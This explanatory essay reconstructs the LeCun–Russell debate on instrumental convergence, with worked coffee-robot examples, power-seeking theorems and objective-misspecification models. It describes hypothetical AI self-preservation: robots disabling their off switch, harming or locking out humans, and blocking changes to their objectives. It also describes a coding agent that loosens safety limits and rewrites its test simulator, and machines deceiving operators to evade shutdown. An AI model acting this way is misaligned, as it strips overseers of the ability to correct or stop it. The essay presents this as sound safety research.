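# LeCun's objection that no one smart enough to build superintelligent AI would give it bad objectives

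## The coffee-fetching robot: the argument LeCun was answering

In September 2019 Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer then at Facebook, wrote that one common fear about AI makes sense only if people are smart enough to design a superintelligent machine but stupid enough to give it a bad objective with no safeguards. He thought such people exist only in a fantasy world.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard AI textbook, had argued for years that giving a machine almost any fixed goal, even fetching coffee, is dangerous. The machine might resist shutdown, gather resources or hurt people, without any malice, because doing so helps it finish its job. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the public Facebook thread in which LeCun replied to Russell. A comment by Elliot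 Olds set off the argument. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist who had just written an article with LeCun, took LeCun's side. Yoshua Bengio, another deep-learning pioneer, pressed LeCun to answer Russell and summed up the positions as the thread went on.

An *objective* is the quantity that designers build or train a system to maximise; researchers also call it the objective function or the reward. An *instrumental goal* is a goal an agent pursues because it helps to achieve another goal, as when a robot stays switched on to finish a task. *Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that agents with very different final goals have the same instrumental goals, such as surviving and acquiring resources. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro proposed an early version in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the usual definition in 2012.

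Bostrom's definition combines two claims that the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) separates in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. The first is that certain things, such as staying in operation, would make an agent more likely to achieve a wide range of goals. The second is that many intelligent agents will therefore pursue those things. Thorstad gives the example of money, which would help with many of his goals. It doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

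### How the quarrel began

LeCun has argued his side since 2015. In an interview that year for the BBC's *Intelligent Machines* series, he called robot takeovers in the style of *The Terminator* entertaining but unrealistic. He said humans have drives that make them harm each other, including self-preservation and a need for food that leads to a need for power, and he saw no reason to build robots with the same drives. In an email interview the same year, Business Insider's *Here's what Facebook's artificial intelligence expert thinks about the technology's future*, he again said that AIs would have destructive emotions only if people built them in.

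Russell thought this overlooked the source of the trouble. In his 2016 Scientific American article *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, he described a robot whose only directive is to fetch coffee. Nobody gives it a wish to survive. But it cannot deliver coffee if it is switched off, so it has a strong incentive to disable its own off switch, or even to kill anyone who might interfere.

The disagreement turned personal in March 2017, in a *Vanity Fair* article by Maureen Dowd (recommended in Fortune, 2017). Dowd quoted Russell calling LeCun's view "simply and mathematically false". Russell said that any goal gives a machine a reason to preserve its existence, and that people had explained this to LeCun "in very simple terms". LeCun read the passage as an insult to his intelligence and was still quoting it two and a half years later.

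On 26 September 2019, LeCun posted a link to *Don't Fear the Terminator*, the Scientific American article he had written with Zador. They argued that people conflate intelligence with a drive to dominate because the two went together in primate history. In their view, intelligence is an adaptation like horns or claws, which provides a means of achieving goals but not the goals themselves. LeCun and Zador pointed to orangutans, which are clever and largely solitary, and to female Asian elephants, which cooperate closely without clear dominance hierarchies. They suggested that the urge to dominate correlates more closely with testosterone than with intelligence. AI systems, they argued, never needed a survival instinct because they never went through natural selection.

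This doesn't answer Russell's argument. Natural selection is one way to get a survival drive, and its absence doesn't rule out others. In an October 2019 article, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Russell replied directly to LeCun's 2015 remark, arguing that self-preservation would arise without any instinct, as a subgoal of whatever objective people do build in. LeCun and Zador wrote that intelligence can serve whatever goals we set for it. Russell's argument depends on the same premise, since people who can give a machine any goal can give it the sole goal of fetching coffee.

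Olds put the point to LeCun in the first comment under the post. Olds argued that a generally intelligent AI given the goal of making as much money as possible in the stock market would resist shutdown, because it couldn't make money once shut down, and would try to become more powerful, because power would help it make more. Any smart agent with a goal will behave like this, Olds wrote, "unless we do something special to counteract it".

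Much of the later dispute is about that last clause. Olds's claim was about what a goal leads to if nobody intervenes. LeCun eventually answered with a list of safeguards, arguing that of course people would intervene. Someone can accept everything Olds wrote and still agree with LeCun, provided that the "something special" is easy, obvious and reliable.

### The coffee problem in numbers

Russell joined in with a stronger claim, based on a toy *Markov decision process* (MDP), a mathematical model of an agent that chooses actions step by step, with known probabilities and rewards. The agent's only reward comes from fetching the coffee. A human has some probability, "however small", of switching the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state, and it is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected reward. Russell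 wrote that the optimal policy necessarily includes pressing the button, even though the model contains no hatred or survival instinct. He called this a simple mathematical observation that nobody could argue away.

Russell gave no figures, but a simple example illustrates the argument. Suppose the coffee is worth 1, the trip takes 10 steps, and the human switches the robot off at each step with probability 0.01. A robot that leaves the human alone fetches the coffee with probability $0.99^{10}$, or about 0.904. A robot that first disables the human, which carries no penalty, succeeds with probability 1. Only the coffee has any value in this model, so the optimal policy is to disable the human. Cutting the risk of being switched off to 0.001 per step raises the first robot's chance of success to about 0.990, but disabling the human remains optimal as long as the risk is above zero.

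So "however small" holds when pressing the button takes no time. Now suppose pressing it takes one step, during which the human can still act, and the robot discounts its reward by a factor of 0.99 for each step it waits. Discounting is standard in this kind of model. If the robot leaves the human alone, its expected reward is $0.99^{10}$ for surviving times $0.99^{10}$ for the wait, about 0.818. If it disables the human, it faces one risky step and waits eleven in all, which gives $0.99 \times 0.99^{11}$, about 0.886. Disabling the human still gives the higher expected reward, but it no longer does if the risk per step falls from 0.01 to 0.001.

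| Risk of switch-off per step | Button | Leave the human alone | Disable the human first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | free, no discounting | 0.904 | 1 |
| 0.001 | free, no discounting | 0.990 | 1 |
| 0.01 | takes one step, discount 0.99 | 0.818 | 0.886 |
| 0.001 | takes one step, discount 0.99 | 0.8954 | 0.8944 |

Comparing the two products shows that, with a per-step risk $p$, disabling the button is better for the robot when $(1-p)^9 < 0.99$, which means a risk above roughly 0.0011. Below that, the robot loses more by arriving late than it gains in safety. The lost step matters only because of the discounting. Without discounting, spending a step to disable the button would be better at any risk above zero. Russell's "necessarily" is therefore exact only when disabling the button involves no loss under the robot's objective.

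This corrects Russell's wording, but I don't think it weakens the argument much, because the threshold shrinks as the task gets longer. On an errand of 1,000 steps, with the same discounting, the robot does better by disabling the human whenever the risk per step is above about one in 100,000.

The model also treats the human as a random hazard, because the decision to switch the robot off has no connection to whether the coffee run is a good idea. Russell had already studied that case in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), written with Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues. The robot in that paper can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide. If the action is worth $U$ and the human lets it go ahead with a fixed probability $q$, waiting is worth $qU$ and acting at once is worth $U$. Setting $U = 1$ and $q = 0.904$ gives the coffee figures. But if the robot is unsure what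 the action is worth to the human, and the human blocks it only when it would do harm, waiting is never the worse choice, because the human's decision carries information. The coffee robot has no such doubt, because its objective is fixed and it treats that objective as complete.

### Zador's challenge

Zador objected to the word "optimal", asking why killing the human would be the optimal solution. A robot that was not omnipotent would take a considerable risk by killing people, since they might retaliate or build protector robots at least as well armed as the coffee robot. An omnipotent robot would have endless other ways to keep itself running, such as putting an impenetrable forcefield around its off switch. Zador concluded that the scenarios in which killing all humans is the best plan are "probably close to a set of measure 0", meaning almost none.

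Russell replied sarcastically, asking whether 2 + 2 doesn't equal 4 just because the answer would be different if one of the 2s were a 3. He had described a specific model in which switching off the human is optimal. Zador answered that a better comparison was finding two numbers that add up to 4. In his comparison, the killer robot is like the answer 642 and −638, which is correct but hardly the natural one.

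Both had a point, as the coffee example shows. Suppose an attempt to disable the human might fail, and a failed attempt ends the errand. Leaving the human alone still succeeds with probability 0.904, so attacking improves the robot's chance of fetching the coffee only if the attack fails less than about 9.6% of the time. If the switch-off risk is 0.001 a step, the attack has to fail less than 1% of the time. Retaliation can thus make violence a bad plan for a weak robot, as Zador argued. But this protection depends on the robot being weak, and people who worry about superintelligence have in mind machines that would seldom fail.

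The forcefield example weakened Zador's case. Russell pointed out that a robot that prevents anyone from ever switching it off is also one of the outcomes he was trying to avoid. Zador had shown that killing is seldom the best way for a robot to stay switched on, but he had assumed that the robot would try to stay on.

### How many objectives reward seeking power?

Alex Turner, then a doctoral student, was working on a mathematical theory of instrumental convergence that was not yet ready when the thread appeared. Turner later judged the exchange badly confused because nobody in it had stated the question that divided them: given an environment and a set of beliefs about which objective the agent may have, how probable is it that seeking power is optimal? Someone worried about training would instead ask how probable it is that the system learns to seek power. Single examples, such as a coffee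 robot or a harmless orangutan, do little to settle either question.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, whose conference version appeared in 2021, answered the version about optimality. They cite both LeCun and Zador's article and the Facebook thread as places where people put such worries down to anthropomorphism. Their definition of power is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. For a state $s$ and discount rate $\gamma$ they write

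$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right].$$

Here $R$ is a reward function drawn from some distribution, and $V^*_R$ is the most reward an agent can collect from $s$ onwards. The formula subtracts the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect, and the fraction in front keeps the total finite. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a shutdown state has POWER of 1/2, because the agent can collect only that state's reward, which averages 1/2. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two states has POWER of 2/3, the expected value of the larger of two such random numbers.

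The main example is a tiny world in which the agent starts by choosing to shut down, enter a left room or enter a right room, and cannot go back. It can remain permanently in any of four states: shutdown, one state in the left room and two in the right. The rewards 4, 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to these states, one to each, in 24 ways, with zero reward everywhere else. Shutdown gets the highest reward in six of these assignments. In the other 18, an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward avoids shutdown.

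Turner and colleagues prove a general form of this. Any reward function's rewards can be reshuffled among the states. If the agent can settle somewhere other than shutdown, then avoiding shutdown maximizes long-run average reward for at least half of all the reshufflings. Turner and Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), raised the figure for the tiny world to at least three-quarters, which matches the 18 in 24. They add that in Pac-Man, which has thousands of possible futures, perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it optimal to die immediately. The tendency comes from the structure of the environment, in which shutdown is one outcome and staying on leads to many, so the proof doesn't need to assume a survival instinct.

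That vindicates the core of what Russell told *Vanity Fair*, minus the phrase "any goal whatsoever". Some goals do favour shutdown. They are outnumbered.

But the theorem concerns optimal policies in finite MDPs, and trained systems are rarely optimal. Turner and colleagues say they have not proved that superintelligent agents will seek power. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), has a chapter that extends the theory to learned policies, and *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a further step by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár in 2023. They assume that training leaves an agent with some goal consistent with the rewards it received, and argue that such an agent will probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their argument is also theoretical and includes no experiment. Turner has since become more doubtful about the starting point, and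 now calls it a misconception to treat a reward function as a statement of a system's goal. He sees reward as a signal that changes a network during training, and treats what the trained network pursues as a separate question.

Thorstad doubts that counting states means much even for ideal agents. In Thorstad's example, the single shutdown state is replaced with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. By the theorem's own logic, most reward functions now favour Dreamland, so designers could remove the danger by adding harmless states. If a sensible agent would see that Dreamland is equivalent to shutdown, then the number of states is not a good guide to what the agent would do. Thorstad also notes that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity. Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*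 (2025) is somewhat more favourable to the thesis. Tarsney finds at least an element of truth in it but limited predictive use, because one often cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. The prediction is more useful for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

The most important limit for LeCun's objection is that the count weights every reshuffling equally, although designers don't choose objectives at random. Thorstad gives the example of a person who values helping an old lady across the street and abhors robbing her. Swapping those two values yields another possible person, but it isn't luck that the first person isn't a robber. Turner and colleagues grant that AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that reward functions without bad incentives to seek power may still be hard to find, whereas LeCun thought finding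 them would be easy.

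## LeCun's objection, premise by premise

LeCun thought it easy because nobody able to design a super-intelligent machine would be "ridiculously stupid to the point of giving it moronic objectives with no safeguards". In steps, the argument is:

1. An AI acquires dangerous instrumental goals only if its objective has no safeguards.
2. Only a fool would leave the safeguards out.
3. People able to build a superintelligent machine are not fools.

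If all three are true, nobody will build the dangerous machine.

In 2015, LeCun saw no reason for robots to have a drive for self-preservation. He concedes more in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, where he insists that he understands instrumental convergence. He also writes that the robot's self-preservation instinct disappears once it has delivered the coffee, which implies that it had one until then. So he accepts Russell's logic but denies that the situation Russell describes will arise.

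He adds that instrumental goals are much weaker drives than built-in ones, and the coffee figures support him in one respect. Disabling the human raises the robot's expected reward only from 0.904 to 1, a gain of less than a tenth of a coffee. Any part of the objective that counts for more than that will outweigh the robot's incentive to stay on.

### The five protections

LeCun listed five ways to deal with a badly designed machine. He called them escalating solutions, where the later ones are for use if the earlier ones fail.

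The mildest is that the task ends. Once the coffee has arrived, the robot has no reason to stay on and its owner can turn it off. That helps only if the task has a clear end and the robot does no harm before reaching it. Olds's stock-market trader never finishes its task, and the coffee robot disables the human at the start of the errand, before it becomes indifferent to being turned off.

For open-ended objectives like the trader's, LeCun relied on *safeguard terms*, parts of an objective that penalise or rule out harmful behaviour. These would have to cover every harmful way of reaching the goal, including ways the designers haven't imagined.

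LeCun expected designers to leave some terms out of the objective, so he also wanted a mechanism for adding new ones when unforeseen bad behaviour appears. That mechanism works only if someone notices the behaviour while people can still undo the damage, and if the machine allows the change. A robot with a fixed objective evaluates a proposed change by its current objective. If the new term would mean less coffee, the robot raises its expected reward by blocking the change, just as it does by blocking the off switch.

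Failing that, people could attack the machine physically. LeCun pointed out that a superintelligent machine would still have a physical size and material needs, and that a virus can kill a person without any intelligence. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, doubt that this would work. They argue that a superintelligence could keep copies of itself in many places, or embed itself so deeply in power grids and financial networks that shutting it down would disrupt society. They assume a machine far better than people at almost everything, including planning and persuasion. LeCun's point still holds against a weaker machine, if somebody notices the danger in time.

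His last resort was a second machine, built solely to neutralise the first. He wrote that with similar computing power the second machine would win every time, because specialised machines always beat general ones. That may be true in chess, where the contest is fixed, but a machine trying to avoid destruction can choose where and how to compete, so its opponent can't specialise in one kind of contest. Bengio also understood Russell to be worried that these defensive machines would be armed and could have bad objectives themselves. LeCun answered that they would be like police, with jurisdiction only over other AIs.

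LeCun also wrote that if people can build AI systems clever enough to foil their attempts to set objectives, they can build equally powerful systems to set those objectives. He compared this to a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces outputs such as images and another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. Bengio replied that such discriminators tend to be biased. If engineers freeze the discriminator and train the other network against it, that network tends to converge on a single kind of output that scores well, so the discriminator has to keep learning too. Bengio thought there was much more research to do on how machines could learn moral objectives.

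The five protections together look stronger than any one of them, but how much stronger depends on whether they fail independently. If each failed independently one time in ten, all five would fail together once in 100,000 cases. But a machine able to deceive its operators could undermine several at once, because the people who add new terms, cut the power or send in the second machine all need to know what the first one is doing. If one badly designed machine in twenty could defeat all five, they would fail together in at least 5% of cases.

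### A penalty and a jammed switch

LeCun's argument relies mostly on safeguard terms, and the coffee example shows how they can work. Suppose the designer subtracts 0.5 from the robot's reward if it disables the human. Disabling the human now yields 0.5, while leaving the human alone still yields 0.904, so the robot leaves the human alone, as LeCun said it would. Any penalty above 0.096 would have been enough.

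Now suppose the robot can jam its off switch, so that pressing it does nothing. The designer didn't think of this, so jamming carries no penalty and yields 1, and the robot does it. The designer then penalizes jamming as well, so the robot locks the human out of the kitchen instead.

| Objective | Leave the human alone | Disable the human | Jam the switch | Lock the door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee only | 0.904 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
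| 0.5 penalty for disabling | 0.904 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 penalty for disabling or jamming | 0.904 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

If $c_i$ is the penalty on route $i$, the robot compares 0.904 with $1-\min_i c_i$, so only the smallest penalty matters. If ninety-nine routes are penalized and a hundredth is not, the robot can still use the hundredth. The penalties also have to grow with the value of the task. If the errand were worth 100, leaving the human alone would yield 90.4, while disabling the human at a penalty of 0.5 would yield 99.5, so that penalty would no longer deter the robot.

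LeCun could answer that a sensible designer would penalise anything that makes people less able to switch the robot off, instead of penalising specific methods. That is a better safeguard, and it would cover both the jammed switch and the locked door. But such a penalty is difficult to define. It has to cover a persuasive lie about why the robot must stay on, for example, but not a truthful report that the coffee is nearly ready.

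In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that designers can usually patch an objective against any failure they have identified, but that there are too many possible failures to list in advance. They imagine a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its reward depends on having few outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. Then it rewrites the simulator so that the tests still pass.

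Their main theorem sets a minimum on how much information about the designers' real preferences a safe objective must contain:

$$\text{bits}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{p}\;d_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^{\dagger})\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(v)\big).$$

Here $V^{\dagger}$ is the lowest acceptable value, and $v$ is roughly the value that results when a very capable agent pursues an arbitrary objective. The function $d_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two are, and $p$ is the chance that the agent could bring about the most attainable outcome. A small $p$ raises the requirement because the objective has to specify many safe alternatives in case the preferred outcomes turn out to be impossible.

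How alarming this is depends on the numbers. With $V^{\dagger}=0.5$, $v=0.01$ and $p$ at one in a million, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes. But Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing a single outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that the objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

The theorem also assumes that an agent that learns the value of one outcome learns nothing about the others. An extended version allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes but none between groups. A defender of LeCun can reject that restriction, since a robot that has learned not to disable people might well generalise to leaving its switch alone. The theorem also covers only fixed objectives that score outcomes, whereas LeCun wanted objectives that people could update.

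Even so, the jammed switch shows that LeCun's argument is ambiguous. If "no safeguards" means none at all, perhaps only a fool would build such a machine, but a machine with some safeguards can be dangerous too. If it means that at least one necessary safeguard is missing, the danger does depend on having "no safeguards", but leaving one out of a very long list is not foolish. The phrase must mean the same thing in both premises for the argument to work, and neither meaning makes both premises plausible.

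### Brakes, children and corporations

LeCun compared Russell's warning to saying that cars without brakes will kill people. He agreed that they would, but asked why anyone would be so stupid as to leave out the brakes. The comparison suits a hazard that one device can control. Brakes reduce speed, which makes most crashes less likely or less severe, including those the designers never thought of. A car also has no objective that would be served by cutting its own brake lines, whereas the coffee robot gets more reward with its off switch jammed.

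Other examples LeCun gave in the thread support his objection less well. He wrote that early jetliners lost wings, early cars had no seat belts and roads had no speed limits, but the engineers who built those cars and planes were not fools. His point was that every new technology involves mistakes and people correct them. That is easier to defend than the claim about stupidity, but it holds only if people survive the early mistakes and can still correct them.

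He thought societies had long experience with such correction. Parents teach children how to behave, and laws give adults new reasons not to steal. Societies also correct corporations and governments, which LeCun described as super-human and super-intelligent. He expected machines to be much easier to control, because engineers can change a machine's objective directly, while laws can only reward and punish people. Bengio agreed that people have much more control over machines.

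LeCun admitted that correcting corporations and governments sometimes fails, and called this a more immediate existential threat than AI. That is a problem for his comparison, because corporations and governments are the only examples on his list more powerful than the individuals who try to correct them. Bengio also worried that correction gets harder as agents become more powerful. He wrote that bad objectives did limited, local damage when agents were weak, but that more capable agents exploit loopholes more easily and do greater damage, which leaves less time to react.

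### Clever builders, poor specifications

The premise that builders of superintelligence are not fools is plausible, but skill at building a system may not include skill at specifying its objective. A team can measure whether its trading system makes more money than last year's, but it has no comparable way to check that its objective leaves nothing out. LeCun agreed in the thread that designing good objectives is hard, although he had also said that "simple terms in the objective" would easily prevent the behaviour Russell feared. If the work is hard, smart people can fail at it. Skill at building can also make the failure worse. In the model that Marklund and colleagues use, random or simple behaviour is safe, and the catastrophe comes from an agent that is extremely good at pursuing a flawed objective.

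Readers on a forum that reposted the thread complained that LeCun had never explained how to write the safeguards. One noted that nobody had yet found a concrete method, so people could fail without being stupid. Another matched the five protections to problems that safety researchers were already working on: limiting an AI to bounded tasks, making it follow norms, making it accept correction (corrigibility), confining it, and using AI systems to help keep other AI systems safe. That reader thought all five were reasonable ideas but much harder than they looked.

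A third reader suggested in defence that nobody knew how to build a generally intelligent machine either, so designing safeguards for one might be like designing a nuclear reactor without knowing any nuclear physics. The methods might become clear once the design did. LeCun similarly wrote that, without even the beginnings of a design for such machines, the participants were "arguing about the sex of angels". This is a fair reason to doubt both confident predictions of disaster and, equally, the idea that a few simple terms will be enough.

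### Pinker's version, and builders who are not sensible

The psychologist Steven Pinker made much the same argument before LeCun. In the Popular Science article *We're told to fear robots*, adapted from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, he called the disaster scenarios self-refuting because they require people gifted enough to design an all-powerful AI yet "so moronic that they would give it control of the universe" without testing it. In LeCun's version, the designers' mistake is leaving out safeguards rather than skipping tests.

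Pinker repeated the argument in 2019, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, and added historical evidence. Death rates from accidents at work, at home and in transport have fallen by more than 95% since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century. Pinker credits a culture of safety in which governments and engineers learned from accident statistics. This is evidence that societies get better at making technology safe. But those statistics counted people killed and injured, and the method works only when accidents are small enough to learn from.

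Pinker was blunter in a letter that appears in Why Evolution Is True's *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019). He wrote that no one would ever build a machine with the single goal of making paperclips, and that even his Cuisinart has a safety guard. He accused Russell of a "two-step" in which he imagines a technology without obvious safeguards, then announces that it needs them. The charge is fair when the missing safeguard is obvious, as in the original coffee example, but it doesn't apply to the robot that jams its switch after its designer has added a sensible penalty.

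Pinker's advice about a malevolent and tamper-proof "Doomsday Computer" was simply not to build one. That is good advice for a single sensible builder, but there may be many builders. If twenty groups could each build a dangerous machine, and each independently has a 99% chance of getting the safeguards right, the chance that at least one gets them wrong is about 18%.

Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at IBM, asked in the thread why anyone would build machines that did not share human values. Richard Mallah, who works on AI safety, answered that an objective would need too many caveats for anyone to add each one explicitly. He also pointed to strong pressure to make money from AI before it is safe enough. Bengio asked how anyone could guarantee, even if safe methods exist, that no single person would act stupidly, or more likely greedily, and release a dangerous system. He didn't think the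 system had to be superintelligent for this to matter. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he co-wrote, raises the possibility that hostile actors could turn a non-agentic AI into a dangerous agent.

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct Pinker's advice as part of a wider argument that humanity will pass several checkpoints at which it can stop. They find the decision whether to build the machine more promising than any later checkpoint, but only if people can recognise a dangerous system in advance and cooperate to prohibit it. They cite the 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology, which asked laboratories to pause the most powerful AI experiments for six months. No leading laboratory paused. This is stronger evidence that one group's judgement does not bind the others than that the laboratories were reckless.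 The evidence of recklessness is weak because they may have thought the systems of 2023 safe.

### Would the machine know what we meant?

Unlike LeCun, Pinker also argued that the scenarios require an AI brilliant enough to rewire brains yet so imbecilic that it misunderstands a simple instruction. He thinks intelligence includes working out what a speaker means and balancing conflicting goals, so engineers wouldn't have to remember to add these abilities. This is a separate objection from LeCun's because it relies on the machine's good sense rather than the designers'. That good sense could protect people even from a careless designer.

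*Fetch The Coffee!*, an essay posted a month after the Facebook thread, develops the idea in LeCun's defence. A general-purpose robot told to fetch coffee has to work out whose coffee is meant and how much to bring. It has to know that freezing the coffee to avoid spills is wrong, and that downloading a picture of a cup doesn't count. The essay argues that a robot that gets all this right from general principles would be oddly inconsistent if it also thought killing someone on the way was fine. So general intelligence might bring at least some safeguards with it.

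Thorstad offers a more recent version. He told GPT-4o, a language model he describes as far from the best, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up research, the model answered that it would not and gave moral reasons. Thorstad concludes that we can't simply assume a future system would need to be given its goals as crude, literal instructions.

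This weakens stories in which a machine fails to grasp an ordinary request. But a system can know what people want without pursuing it, as Pinker argued in the same essay: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." The coffee robot could jam its switch even if it understood what people wanted. Thorstad's question tested what a model would say about a plan. The answer is good evidence of moral understanding, but much weaker evidence of how a system would act after being trained to maximise a flawed reward.

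## Russell's reply: capable designers choose wrong objectives

When Francesca Rossi asked why anyone would build machines that did not share human values, Russell answered that people were doing it "all the time". In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, he blamed the usual way of building AI, not the intelligence of the people who build it. In what he calls the *standard model*, designers build a machine to optimise a fixed objective and assume that this objective is everything they want. Russell saw no hope of working out the right objective in advance and then installing it. If he is right, even smart designers can give a machine the wrong objective.

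His examples were social media companies, which maximised clicks, fossil-fuel companies, which maximise profit, and Google, which built a photo-labelling system that minimised its total error. In 2015 that system labelled a picture of Black software developer Jacky Alciné and a friend as "gorillas". Under an objective that only counts errors, this mistake counts the same as confusing two breeds of dog.

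### What happens to the things left out

Russell had described the mechanism before the thread. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, quotes his explanation that if a system optimises over $n$ variables but its objective depends on only $k$ of them, it will often set the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those others, the result may be very bad. Muehlhauser was answering a post in which LeCun had written that a robot takeover would require many stupid engineering mistakes at once, whereas on Russell's account omitting one variable that people care about could be enough.

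The omitted variables end up at extreme values because resources are limited. The system can take resources from an omitted variable and use them for a stated one, and the objective sets no limit on how far this goes.

Russell compared this to externalities in economics, such as the smoke from a factory whose owner counts only profit. Governments can measure and tax pollution, so they can correct the owner's omission unless the polluter is too powerful. Manipulation of people's preferences is much harder to measure or tax. Russell therefore advised against using fixed-objective reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding some of its actions, in systems that deal with people, because such systems would learn to manipulate them.

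### Facebook's wrong objective

LeCun cited his own employer, Facebook, as an example of a company that had successfully corrected its objectives. He wrote that it had stopped maximising clickthroughs several years earlier and stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. He said it had also limited the spread of clickbait and favoured posts shared by friends over posts from publishers.

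Russell thought this supported his point. Capable people had chosen the wrong objective, and Facebook had changed it for that reason. The platform was not very smart, but it was very powerful because it reached billions of people for hours every day. Russell was glad that Facebook could reset the objective, but assumed that the new one was fixed too. He added that nobody could switch the platform off, because it operated inside a corporation designed to maximise profit.

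LeCun called the story unremarkable. He wrote that businesses and governments always steer behaviour with incentives that only approximate what they want, and that they change the incentives when bad side effects appear.

Both readings of the Facebook story are right, but LeCun's reading, like his example of the early jetliners, depends on people correcting mistakes in time, not on designers being too clever to make them. Facebook is only modest evidence that people will do so, because the company stopped ranking posts by time spent long after it stopped ranking them by clicks, and its ranking software had no way to resist either change.

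### Fossil fuels and the 99.9% remark

LeCun also wrote that existential threats to humanity "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell asked whether anyone had designed climate change. People created corporations to maximise profit, and fossil-fuel corporations became extremely powerful. According to Russell, these companies foresaw global warming five decades ago and ran a campaign that outwitted the rest of humanity. He had just attended a National Academy of Sciences meeting where the consensus was that systems for reflecting sunlight away from the Earth were too dangerous to develop, because participants feared that fossil-fuel companies would use them as leverage to keep burning carbon.

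The climate change example is stronger evidence against LeCun's confidence in correction than the Facebook one. Carbon pollution is fairly easy to measure, yet correction has been slow because powerful companies fought it. But that resistance came from people who wanted to keep selling oil, and before Russell raised climate change, LeCun had written that the problems Russell described belonged to law, economics and ethics and had nothing to do with AI as such. An oil company can fight a new law, whereas LeCun counted on engineers' direct access to a machine's objective, though that access helps only if a capable machine doesn't prevent the change.

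Near the end of the thread, LeCun listed four points on which he and Russell might agree:

- Nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed set of incentives.
- Objectives must therefore be updatable.
- People must update them whenever bad effects emerge.
- There should be an easy way to train minor parts of an objective through simple interaction, much as parents educate children.

He thought they still disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a system that was powerful enough to threaten humanity and had a bad objective nobody could modify.

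Bengio had similarly written in his summary that the dispute came down to whether people could handle misalignment. He was uncertain that they could, but thought it reasonable to hope so. He suggested that perhaps LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% probability of fixing the problem, while Russell did not want to risk humanity's existence on those odds.

Bengio proposed the 0.1% figure; neither LeCun nor Zador had offered it. It shows how people could agree about the odds and still disagree about what to do. If failure killed everyone, a 0.1% chance of failure would mean about eight million expected deaths, which would justify a lot of safety research even for someone as optimistic as LeCun. But risk tolerance can't be the whole dispute, because Russell thought the standard model itself was hopeless.

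### When an incomplete objective becomes costly

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when omissions from an objective do serious damage and when updating the objective prevents it. In their model, people value $L$ attributes of the world and always prefer more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The designer can include only $J < L$ attributes in the robot's objective, which the robot then maximizes.

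Their example is a system that recommends content. People care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The value to people is the sum of the four, and the squares of the four cannot add up to more than 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement, because well-being is extremely hard to measure. Suppose none of the four can fall below zero and the system starts with plenty of diversity and well-being:

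| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Stated objective | Value to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The designers' objective is a good one at first, because revenue and engagement are scarce and gaining some is worth the loss of diversity and well-being. It becomes a bad one because the system succeeds at it. In the last step, the system gains 0.14 on its objective and people lose almost 2, which leaves them worse off than if they had never switched the system on.

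The loss in this example is limited because diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives the conditions under which losses have no limit. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, the set of feasible states with utility of at least $u$ must be compact for every $u$.) If this is true and an omitted attribute can fall far enough, fully optimising any incomplete objective will push people's utility below any given level, whatever algorithm the robot uses.

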